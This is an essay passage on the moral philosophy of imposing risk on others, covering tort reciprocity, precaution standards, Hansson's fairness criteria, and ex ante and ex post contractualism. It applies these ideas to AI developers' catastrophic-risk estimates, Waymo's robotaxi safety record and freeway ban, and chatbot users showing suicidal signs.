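Drivers endanger one another and owe each other nothing unless someone crashes. An airline that flew over their homes would seem to owe them more, however careful its pilots were. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) explains this difference by reciprocity, meaning whether people impose similar risks on each other. Two aircraft in the same airspace do so, at least roughly, but a homeowner poses no danger to the planes overhead. According to the summary of American law that Fletcher cites, a pilot who hits another plane is liable only if negligent, while a pilot who crashes into a house is liable regardless.

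Fletcher's principle is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with equal security for everyone else. People must therefore accept the background risks that they all impose on each other, such as those from pets and ordinary driving. Someone who creates a greater and different kind of risk must pay for the injuries it causes. In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a landowner had to pay when his reservoir burst into his neighbour's coal mine, although he was allowed to build the reservoir. Fletcher thinks the landowner would have won in textile country, where many mills had reservoirs and each could flood the others.

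A quarry owner who blasts rock near houses exposes the neighbours to a risk that they don't impose on him. Fletcher would not let them stop the blasting on that ground alone, because he accepts that society may often need an unequal distribution of risk, but he would make the owner pay for any damage. Reciprocity therefore determines who pays for an accident, but we need a further argument to show which risks are permissible.

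### A developer and the public

The five developers in the earlier example endanger each other about equally, much like the mill owners, but the public doesn't endanger them in return. This is true even if a developer's own staff would die in the same catastrophe, because the public isn't imposing that danger on them. Similarly, a quarry owner who lives beside his quarry is at risk from it, but his neighbours don't expose him to any comparable risk.

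On Fletcher's account, a developer owes compensation to anyone its models injure. This demand is reasonable when the injury comes from a wrong drug dose, but no developer could meet it after a global catastrophe.

Fletcher also excuses people who could not have known about a risk. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court denied the farmer compensation because nobody would have anticipated it. A developer might offer the same excuse for harm from a new form of misalignment. The excuse would be weak for Anthropic because its Risk Report discusses the danger of unknown misalignment at length, even though the company cannot know what form that misalignment would take.

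Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral basis for Fletcher's principle. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Ordinary people can do almost nothing to avoid a global risk, which counts against AI developers, but the developers' case may be stronger if the people at risk also share in the benefits of AI.

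### Keating on precaution

Economists generally recommend spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, argues that this is too little when the harm is death or an injury that money cannot repair. Suppose a factory exposes 100 workers to a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fatal lung disease. Better ventilation would remove the risk but would cost 50 million customers a dollar each. If a life is valued at $10 million, the ventilation costs five times as much as the harm it prevents. Keating would still require it, because no customer loses anything comparable to a life.

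Keating finds this idea in two standards in American law. A safety standard removes every significant risk, whatever the cost. It suits limits on pesticide residues in a country with plenty of food, where stricter limits mean only lower profits and slightly higher prices. A feasibility standard reduces significant risks as far as possible without crippling the activity. It suits cotton mills, where dust had left an estimated 35,000 current and former workers, one in twelve, with the most disabling form of brown lung disease. Society needs cotton, so the mills could stay open, but they had to do more than a cost-benefit test would require. Keating exempts insignificant risks because a duty to remove those too would leave people unable to act.

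One AI model may both write advertising slogans and help find new drugs, but only the drugs are a benefit comparable to a life. Suppose the lost sales and customer irritation caused by a filter for questions about pathogens outweigh the harm it is expected to prevent. A developer using a cost-benefit test would remove the filter. Under Keating's standards, the developer should keep it if the risk is significant. If the filter also blocked vaccine research, lives would be at stake whether the developer kept it or removed it, and the developer would have to consider how many in each case.

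Keating developed the argument for industries so large that some deaths are certain. It therefore applies more easily to a chatbot that answers millions of medical questions than to a pandemic that will probably never happen.

Economists object that excessive precaution makes society poorer, and that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Keating replies that nobody experiences society's total wealth, and that the savings cannot compensate people who have died. He adds that there is almost always a cheaper way to save a life, so by the economists' reasoning we would never have to rescue the person in front of us. His reply is convincing when the alternative is cheaper software. But if the money would go to hospitals, the patients have a claim as serious as the workers', and Keating has to count it under his own test.

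### Hansson's criterion

Sven Ove Hansson set out a criterion for acceptable risk in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) and built it up from simpler rules in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when something overrides it.

A risk is not justified just because its benefits to society outweigh it. Hansson imagines a polluting factory whose benefits to Sweden exceed its risks, although the neighbours bear all the health risks and receive only a small share of the gains. Requiring every risk to bring each person exposed to it a benefit that outweighs it would be too strict, because a stranger's drive across Stockholm does not benefit the people he puts at risk. But those people gain from a system in which everyone may drive, so Hansson lets people exchange equal risks.

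He then allows exchanges of different risks. You may live near a factory that makes something you never buy. Someone far away may buy it and live near the factory that makes something you do buy. Each of you bears a risk for the other's benefit. A risk can therefore be acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

This still permits an unfair system. In a society with two classes, the lower class might do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the upper class lives in safety and comfort. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that each exposed person gets a fair share of its advantages. Someone who wants to expose "Ms. Smith" to a risk must justify exposing her in particular, not just show that the risk is worthwhile in general.

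In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson asks for equal influence as well as justice. Each exposed person should have as much say over their exposure as can be given to everyone in the same position without losing the benefits that justify it. Ms. Smith would therefore have some say over her exposure as well as a share of the benefits, but she could not veto the risk.

### Who gains and who is exposed

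People in rich countries use AI more than people in poorer ones. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Use is only a rough measure of benefit, since one good diagnosis may help someone more than many emails written with AI.

AI may also make people in poorer countries safer. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI model checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not find a significant difference in patients' outcomes, so the gain in safety is plausible but unproven.

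The risk of dying in a pandemic is distributed much less equally than the use of AI. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a repeat of the 1918 influenza would kill about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. Those countries had about four-fifths of the world's population, so a person there would have been five or six times as likely to die as someone in a rich country. An engineered disease might spread differently, but survival would still depend partly on hospitals and vaccines.

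Age complicates the comparison. In a Pew survey in early 2025, 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, but only 10% of those aged 65 or over had. Older people may also be in more danger from a pandemic. Before vaccines, COVID-19 killed about 15% of infected 85-year-olds and about 0.01% of infected 25-year-olds, according to Andrew Levin and colleagues (2020), although the 1918 influenza was unusually deadly for young adults. Yet older people have the most to gain soon from better treatments for cancer and heart disease, a benefit that counting chatbot users doesn't measure.

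Data centres resemble Hansson's factory most closely. Yuelin Han and colleagues estimated in 2024 that air pollution linked to American data centres could cause about 1,300 premature deaths in 2030, or about 1 for every 260,000 Americans. But the health cost per household in some low-income communities could be 200 times that in less affected places. Although these figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work, they show how people may bear a risk for a service that is equally available to people living far from the pollution.

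### Whether the exchange can be fair

Equal exposure is not enough to make a risk fair. A technology that gave everyone a 10.1% chance of death would meet that standard, and so would a rule that let everyone drive drunk. Fletcher partly avoids this problem by requiring the maximum security that people can have equally. Keating allows people to exchange risks only if the freedom each gains is worth more than the security each loses. Hansson's criterion also rules out equal exposure to a terrible risk unless each person gains enough to make it worth bearing.

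Speculative benefits make it hard to tell whether someone gains. At the top of Anthropic's range, the earlier example gave each person a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of dying from a new biological weapon. Suppose AI medicine would lower a woman's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 if it worked and reached her in time. Her overall risk of death would fall if the chance of that happening were more than 2%. The 10.1% risk is far harder to justify. Spread over ten years, it is about 1% a year, roughly the death rate from all other causes, so medicine would have to prevent nearly every other death to offset it within that decade.

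A developer can make almost any exchange look fair by promising enough cures, so the timing of the benefits matters too. Keating holds that benefits should normally arrive within the lifetimes of the people who bear the risk. A cure that arrives in 20 years may justify some risk to a child, but it does little for someone who is already very old.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the system. If a developer counted all of modern society, almost any single risk would be acceptable, because nearly everyone is better off in modern society than outside it. It makes more sense to compare people's prospects with and without a given release, and also with a slower or safer one. For practices that endanger one group more than others, Keating requires the arrangement that is best in the long run for the most disadvantaged group. A release that leaves that group better off than it would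 be without AI could fail this test if waiting a year would be better still for the group.

Defenders of AI can reply that its benefits may be so widespread that unequal risks hardly matter. A family beside a data centre might breathe dirtier air but gain far more from better medicine. Hansson can accept this, because his system allows a risk of one kind to be exchanged for a benefit of another. But the family itself has to gain, which cannot be inferred from average benefits. In a later article, *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits. On his view, slightly cheaper software could not make up for one child's fatal asthma attack, even if a very large number of people benefited from it.

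### What a developer would have to publish

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson proposes first identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations of these roles, weighs risks against benefits for individuals, and examines how both are distributed. An obvious case to examine would be an AI company that decides on a release and profits from it while much of the danger falls on others.

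To pass Hansson's test, a safety framework would need separate estimates for groups with different prospects, such as people in different countries, age groups and income brackets. Totals can hide a group that loses, as in this invented example of a million people:

| Group | Yearly deaths AI causes | Yearly deaths AI prevents | Net change in each person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 people with access to AI medicine | 9 | 90 | 9 in 100,000 lower |
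| 100,000 people without access | 5 | 0 | 5 in 100,000 higher |

AI saves 76 more people than it kills, so it passes a test of total benefits, but it fails Hansson's test because the second group bears five times as much risk per person and gets nothing in return. Anthropic's Risk Reports weigh benefits against risks for the world as a whole, so they would not reveal this unequal split between groups.

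The company would also have to publish how likely the benefits are, when it expects them to reach each group, and how the results would change if it delayed the release. An independent reviewer should check those estimates as carefully as the risk estimates. After the release, the company would need to report whether the promised benefits arrived.

If a group loses, the developer could reduce that group's exposure or give it a larger share of the gains. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) argues that precaution can require redirecting some benefits to people who would otherwise lose. In the example, giving the second group the same medicine would lower each member's overall risk by 5 in 100,000. They would then be better off with AI, but would still gain only about half as much as the first group while bearing five times the risk. Hansson doesn't specify how equal the shares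 must be, so the developer would have to state its own standard and defend it to the second group.

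## Justifying a risk to each person affected

A developer that has to justify a release to the people it leaves worse off needs to know which of their objections would be strong enough to rule it out. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a contractualist test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), arguing that an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject.

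Scanlon allows objections to a principle only on behalf of one person at a time. A woman can object that a principle would injure her or treat her with contempt, but not that it would lower the world's total happiness. She also cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Endörfer adds that contractualists consider what people in a given position normally have reason to want, rather than what particular individuals want. One resident's unusual terror of aircraft would therefore not justify grounding every plane.

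Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's best-known example. A worker has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him requires interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. If we could add up the viewers' annoyance, with enough viewers it would outweigh his pain. Scanlon thinks we must free him, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. Likewise, saving eleven million people a dollar each could not outweigh one death.

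Numbers can still matter when the objections are equally strong. Suppose a lifeguard can reach either a rock with five stranded swimmers or a rock with one. All six have the same objection to drowning, and none of the five can add the other four deaths to her own. But one of the five can object to the lifeguard tossing a coin, even though it would give everyone an even chance. A coin toss would also be right if each rock held one person, so a lifeguard who uses it here acts as if that swimmer were not there. Scanlon uses an argument like this to let numbers break ties, although some philosophers think it tacitly relies on the adding up that he rejects.

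### Why risk divides contractualists

The test becomes much harder to apply when nobody knows who will be hurt. Endörfer imagines ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly, and asks whether airlines may fly over them if each person has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris.

Judged ex post, the injured person's objection counts in full. This judgment doesn't require hindsight, because the ex post view compares the outcomes that each principle would foreseeably bring to different people, as Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. If the risks are independent, the chance that debris injures nobody is about 1 in 22,000. Someone will almost certainly lose far more than a traveller who has to take the train, so on this view the flights are wrong.

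The same reasoning would forbid much of ordinary life. Elizabeth Ashford objected in 2003 that avoiding every remote risk to people who don't benefit would be extremely burdensome. Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that when contractualists extend their principles to ordinary risky conduct, they either rule out all action or end up adding up harms and benefits after all.

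On the ex ante view, each person under the flight path can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of injury. People accept small risks like this when they cycle to work, and a traveller who would certainly lose the chance to fly has a stronger objection. Rahul Kumar defends this answer, but would also require airlines to take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Scanlon favoured the ex post view in 1998 and later changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now prefer the ex ante view or a mixture of both.

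The ex ante answer is most convincing when the person at risk also flies, because her benefit outweighs her risk. An Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with aircraft gets no such benefit. A contractualist can reply that he gains from living in a society where people may pursue their own ways of life, even if some of these impose small risks on others. This reply resembles Hansson's system of risk-taking, and a developer could stretch the reply just as far.

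Endörfer defends the ex post view by adding compensation. If $500,000 would fully compensate the farmer for his injury, and the airlines guarantee to pay it, his objection is no longer stronger than the travellers'. The ex ante view cannot explain why he should get this money, since someone indifferent to risk would prefer $1 upfront for being exposed to the risk, which is twice the expected value of the guarantee. But it would be callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that the dollar was his compensation. This is a good argument about injuries that money can repair, but it doesn't show how the ex post view could permit activities that kill people.

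### Three vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, makes a detailed case for the ex ante view. His main example concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, combines two versions of it into a choice among three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child, but the virus leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg.
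- The unreliable vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed. It has a 0.1% chance of failing, independently for each child, and a child for whom it fails will die.
- The selective vaccine protects 999,000 children completely. It is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

A contractualist who judges ex post must choose the paralysing vaccine over the other two. With the unreliable vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one death is practically certain. A child who dies has a stronger objection than a child who loses the use of a leg, so the contractualist must accept a million children each losing the use of a leg.

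Frick thinks this is a mistake, and asks what a doctor should do for one child. Suppose, using Rüger's numbers, that life in full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The unreliable vaccine then has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 for the child, compared with 8 for the paralysing vaccine, so a doctor who cared only about this child would choose the unreliable one. Adding other children in the same position, even a million of them, gives her no reason to change her mind. Afterwards she could tell even the dying children that she had chosen the vaccine that gave each of them the best prospects.

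She could not say this to the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine is certain to fail. Frick would therefore choose the unreliable vaccine over the paralysing one, and the paralysing one over the selective one, although the unreliable and selective vaccines have the same expected number of deaths. With the selective vaccine there are particular children who we know will die, whereas with the unreliable one we know only that some children will.

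### Identified and statistical victims

Frick gives identified victims priority for the same reason in his second example. A miner is trapped and will die unless we rescue him. For the same money, we could make the mine safer for the 100 other people who will work there, cutting each one's risk of dying in an accident from 3% to 1%. That would prevent two expected deaths, but Frick would rescue the trapped man because he faces certain death, while each of the others would lose only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. The man's priority doesn't depend on anyone knowing his name or feeling more sympathy for him.

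Frick thinks the ex post view implies that we should abandon the trapped miner, because two deaths outnumber one. Rüger replies that two is only the average number of deaths the safety work would prevent. The chance that it would prevent at least two is about 60%, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account instead of treating both deaths as certain.

If 1,000 people will work in the mine instead of 100, rescuing the trapped man leads to 20 expected deaths. Each worker's objection is no stronger than before, so the ex ante test still favours the rescue. Frick admits that this goes too far and would let other moral principles, such as concern for the total loss of life, override contractualism in such cases. Rüger answers that defenders of the ex post view could use the same principles to avoid its worst results, and that a theory that relies so heavily on other principles may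 not add much. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations but may not be able to provide a complete ethics of risk.

The problem grows with the number of people exposed. In risk A of the earlier four-risk example, each of a billion people faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. Suppose one engineer could remove that risk by giving up a weekend. At $10 million per life, avoiding the risk is worth $10 to each person, and most engineers would want more than that for a weekend. On the ex ante test alone, she could refuse, and about 1,000 people would die. The test cannot be the only limit on a technology that exposes almost everyone, because it lets a slight burden on one person outweigh 1,000 foreseeable deaths.

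### When nobody knows who the victims are

The ex ante test's verdict can also change just because people learn more. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. The reinforced glass would stop the bullets, but splinters would permanently disfigure all 25 people, reducing the value of each one's life from 10 to 9.5.

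If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her, because death is far worse than disfigurement. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, for an expected value of about 9.62. If he shoots at the reinforced boxes, each hostage's expected value is about 9.52. Under the ex ante test, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

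The ex ante test would require saving the person in the ordinary box if fewer than 20 people were behind reinforced glass, and letting that person die if there were more than 20. A test of totals would switch at the same number, because 20 losses of 0.5 add up to 10, the value of one life. When everyone faces the same gamble, each person's expected gain is the total expected gain divided by the number of people, so an ex ante contractualist would make the same choices as someone who maximises expected totals.

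Frick can accept this result, since he holds that numbers may matter by affecting each individual's prospects. But his view gives a developer a reason to avoid finding out who will be harmed. Suppose doctors have tested the million children and then lost the records, so they know the selective vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000 children but no longer know which ones. Rüger argues that the ex ante view must now permit that vaccine, even though the same children will die as before.

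Frick argues in defence that we owe people a reasonable effort to find out who would be harmed. He would permit the vaccine if identifying the vulnerable children were extremely expensive, but not if a cheap test could identify them. By this standard, a company could not plead ignorance about which patients its medical AI fails if it could easily have checked. The standard is still vague, because someone has to decide how much the company should spend on checking.

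Steuwer argues that a risk should not be easier to justify just because we don't know whom it will harm. Suppose a government can avert a disaster either by a measure that will cause one known man to lose his leg, or by releasing dust over the 40 million people of California. The dust will kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is. On Frick's view, the government should release the dust because each Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying from it. Steuwer replies that the person with the predisposition is certain to die if the government releases the dust, and can object as strongly as anyone facing certain death, whether or not officials know who that person is.

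Steuwer gives a different answer if a truly random process would select the victim. In another version of the case, a giant roulette wheel in the sky kills one Californian, and nothing determines in advance which one. Nobody is doomed before the wheel spins, so Steuwer would allow the government to spin it instead of taking the man's leg. The person who loses at least had a real chance of survival.

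Steuwer accepts that the ethics of a vaccine can therefore depend on biology. The vaccine might kill one person in a million through a random mutation, in which case the victims were unlucky, or through a gene they already had, in which case it was certain to kill them. Regulators could find his distinction hard to use, because they often don't know which mechanism is at work. Rüger also doubts whether objective chances of this kind exist. If they don't, it is already settled who will die, and Steuwer's view would forbid nearly as much as the ex post view.

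### Dividing an act into stages

A plan can be in everyone's interest at the start but terrible for someone later. Suppose doctors could draw lots to choose a few people for deadly experiments whose results would save many more lives. The plan improves everyone's chances of survival before the draw, but the doctors then have to kill particular people who no longer have anything to gain. Frick rules this out with his Decomposition Test, which requires every step of a plan to be justifiable to each person when someone carries it out.

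Steuwer uses the same test to explain a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War. The mathematician Anatol Rapoport told the story but could not vouch for it. Only one plane in four survived its crew's full series of missions. Under an alternative plan, half the planes would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. Nobody adopted the plan, although it would have raised each airman's chance of survival from 25% to 50%. After the selection, commanders would have had to send particular men to certain death.

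The Decomposition Test needs a way to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Frances Kamm compares two rules for ambulances. The first lets ambulances speed to hospital, which saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. The second also forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian in the road if the delay would kill their five patients. Many people would accept speeding but not the ban on braking. Both rules could improve everyone's prospects beforehand, but the test can rule out the second because it eventually requires a driver to choose to run over a particular person.

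However, if a city programs driverless ambulances not to brake, humans make their last decision before anyone has stepped into the road. The program passes the test if programming is the city's only act, but fails if each later failure to brake is a separate step. The pedestrian dies in the same way on either description, so a developer should not be able to escape an objection by automating the final step.

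The ex post view's verdict can also depend on how a decision is divided. In another of Steuwer's examples, every Californian will lose a little finger because of polluted groundwater unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of death. If the state decides for everyone, there is about a 63% chance that somebody dies, and the ex post view may well forbid the chemical. If Santa Barbara County decides for its roughly 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1%, which may be a weaker objection than the certain loss of a finger. The view could therefore permit every county to add the chemical while forbidding the state to do so, though each resident's risk is the same. A company could exploit the same loophole by releasing a model in one small country at a time.

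### Adding up comparable harms

Scanlon's ban on adding up objections is hard to accept when all the harms are serious. Derek Parfit imagined a person called Blue who, like a million others, will die at 30. We can either give Blue 40 more years or give Blue and each of the others 5 more years. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose 5 under the first. Strict contractualism therefore favours Blue, even though the others would together lose five million years of life.

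Limited aggregation is a compromise that Scanlon himself suggested and Kamm, among others, has defended. It lets us add up weaker objections against a stronger one only if each is serious enough to be relevant by comparison. Losing five years of life may be relevant to losing forty, in which case enough people who each lose five years can outweigh Blue. Missing fifteen minutes of football is not relevant to suffering agonising electric shocks, however many people miss it. The cut-off will always be disputable, but a view with a vague cut-off is more plausible than one on which no number of slightly weaker objections can outweigh a stronger one.

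A tiny chance of death is harder to classify. If the classification depends on the kind of harm, a one-in-a-million risk of death is relevant to the loss of a leg, and a billion such risks could outweigh it. If it depends on the strength of each person's objection, the risk is trivial, and no number of people exposed to it could outweigh the loss of the leg.

Steuwer argues that we should classify objections by their strength, because otherwise we would have to reduce one person's risk of death by 1 in 40 million rather than let a million people watch the rest of a match. He seems right about that case, but if we classify objections this way, limited aggregation doesn't solve the problem of the engineer's weekend. If her lost weekend is serious enough and a $10 risk is trivial, even a billion such risks cannot together outweigh it.

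Limited aggregation works better with the ex post view, under which the deaths in risk A are about 1,000 full objections. Cheaper software could not outweigh those objections but life-saving medicine could, as under Keating's standards.

### Comparing the four risks

Suppose that each of the four earlier risks is an unavoidable result of providing a service worth $20 a year to everyone on Earth. The total benefit is $160 billion. With a life valued at $10 million, the 1,000 expected deaths cost $10 billion, so all four risks pass a test that compares total benefits with total costs. In the ex post column, the worst-off person's objection is discounted by the chance that anyone dies.

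| Risk | Test of totals | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a billion people each face a separate 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death | Pass | Pass: each person's risk is worth $10, less than the $20 benefit | Fail: someone will almost certainly die for other people's $20 |
| B: 10,000 people each face a separate 1 in 10 chance of death | Pass | Fail: nobody would take this risk for $20 | Fail: someone will almost certainly die |
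| C: 1,000 named people will die | Pass | Fail: each of them faces certain death | Fail: each of them will die |
| D: a 1 in 8,000,000 chance that everyone dies | Pass | Pass: each person's risk is worth $1.25 | Pass: probably nobody will die, so the objection is also worth only $1.25 |

These results depend on what the service provides. If it also saved 2,000 patients who would otherwise die, A could pass ex post, because the patients' objections to forbidding the service would be as strong as the objections of A's victims, and there would be more of them. B could pass ex ante if those patients were already close to death, because each would have more at stake than a person with a 1 in 10 risk. B would probably still fail if the 2,000 lives were a statistical gain spread over eight billion people, since each person would gain only a tiny reduction in risk. Many of the cures that AI companies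 promise would bring statistical gains of this sort.

The two contractualist standards can also require very different amounts of benefit. At the top of Anthropic's range for a new biological weapon, each person's yearly risk of death was about 1 in 50,000, valued at $200. Ex ante, the risk could be justified to someone who gained more than $200 a year from AI. Ex post, the worst-off person's objection is valued at $20,000, because there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that someone dies. A patient waiting for a cure might lose more than this if developers held back, but someone who wants faster help with emails would not.

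D, the only one of the four risks that could kill everyone, passes both contractualist standards. Steuwer describes a similar but smaller case, in which a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. He argues that ex post contractualists must permit this risk even where they would forbid the roulette wheel that is certain to kill one person, although both have one expected death. They therefore cannot treat equal expected losses equally. Jay Zemeska extends this conclusion to contractualism in general in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Similarly, A fails the ex post standard but would pass it if either all of the billion people died or none did, even though the expected number of deaths would still be 1,000.

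## Everyday harms from driverless cars, chatbots and automated decisions

Everyday AI harms are closer to risk A than to risk D, because they affect people in separate incidents. For example, a robotaxi hits a cyclist, a chatbot mishandles a conversation with a suicidal teenager, or a benefits office wrongly treats a mother as a fraudster. These harms fall below the catastrophic thresholds in California's SB 53 and in the companies' safety frameworks, however many incidents there are. They are covered instead by vehicle permits for robotaxis, consumer protection and product liability law for chatbots, and data protection and discrimination law for automated decisions.

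### Driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 82%. It also estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

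Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that federal regulators require. The count includes every crash in which someone was allegedly hurt, regardless of fault or whether the injured person was in the robotaxi. Waymo estimates the human rate from police records in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. Without the allowance, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower.

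IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, also found fewer crashes in its independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the earlier Austin result may reflect a small number of miles or the different measure.

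Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones in old vehicles. The 82% figure therefore doesn't show how much safer the robotaxis are than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo's cars also haven't driven far enough for the company to report a separate result for deaths, and they use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison leaves out freeways, which is the most important limitation for recent events.

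California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did so because three robotaxis had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo says that the construction-site incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

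The ban is compatible with Waymo's safety record, because an 82% reduction on city streets is little evidence of safety on freeways. The DMV also acted without waiting for an injury. On Martin Smith's account of rights, the road workers may already have had a complaint, because the DMV described the incursions as "recurring", so another one would have needed no special explanation. Waymo could not answer that complaint by pointing to its good record on city streets.

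### Whether the people a safer car injures can complain

Suppose that human drivers would injure 100 people in a city of a million next year, and that driverless cars would injure 18. Perhaps only 10 of those 18 would also have been injured by human drivers. Driverless cars then spare 90 people and injure 8 who would otherwise have been unharmed.

Waymo's data give some reason to expect that driverless cars will injure different people than human drivers do, because the mix of crashes differs. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes therefore make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

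The eight have no complaint against the cars under a test of totals, since 82 fewer people are hurt. They also have none under ex ante contractualism if everyone in the city is equally exposed, because each resident's yearly risk of injury, including theirs before their accidents, falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 56,000. Ex post, each of the eight has a serious objection to driverless cars, but each of the 90 has an equally serious objection to human drivers if the injuries are similar. The objections of the larger group can then prevail, as in the case of the lifeguard and the two rocks.

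The eight people Waymo would injure have a better argument if harming someone is worse than failing to prevent a harm, because Waymo would only have failed to protect the 90 from other drivers. For a similar reason, most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. But the surgeon picks out a particular patient and uses her body to save the others, and Waymo does neither. A regulator choosing between two kinds of traffic also permits some injuries either way.

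The eight therefore cannot reasonably demand that the cars stay off the road, but they can demand compensation. McCarthy would say that the company justifiably infringed their rights and should pay for the harm. Fletcher would agree about an injured pedestrian, who posed no comparable danger to the car. Compensation is realistic for robotaxis because crashes are frequent enough for insurers to price the risk, although no payment can compensate someone who dies.

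The verdict would change if the eight came from a group that anyone could identify beforehand. Suppose the car's sensors often failed to recognise wheelchairs, so that wheelchair users faced more danger than before while everyone else faced less. Those users could object ex ante, and Hansson would say they were not getting a fair share of the benefits. Waymo reports reductions of at least 82% in injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It doesn't publish separate results for children or disabled people, so its figures cannot rule out such a problem.

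Waymo argues against waiting for perfect technology, citing a RAND Corporation study that found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a good argument for city streets, but Waymo says it has driven too few miles on freeways for a comparison, so nobody can yet assume that its cars are safer there.

Passengers agree to the risk when they book a ride, but pedestrians don't. They rely on public authorisation, which is stronger for driverless cars than for most AI. The residents of Chandler complained that nobody had asked them, and a state permit doesn't fully answer that complaint. But California can restrict the permit, so Waymo no longer has full discretion over the risk. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the freeway restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

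### Chatbots and suicidal users

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that these rates represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

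OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had grown to more than 900 million weekly users by February, and by September the company claimed over a billion. If the 2025 rates still hold, at least 1.5 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

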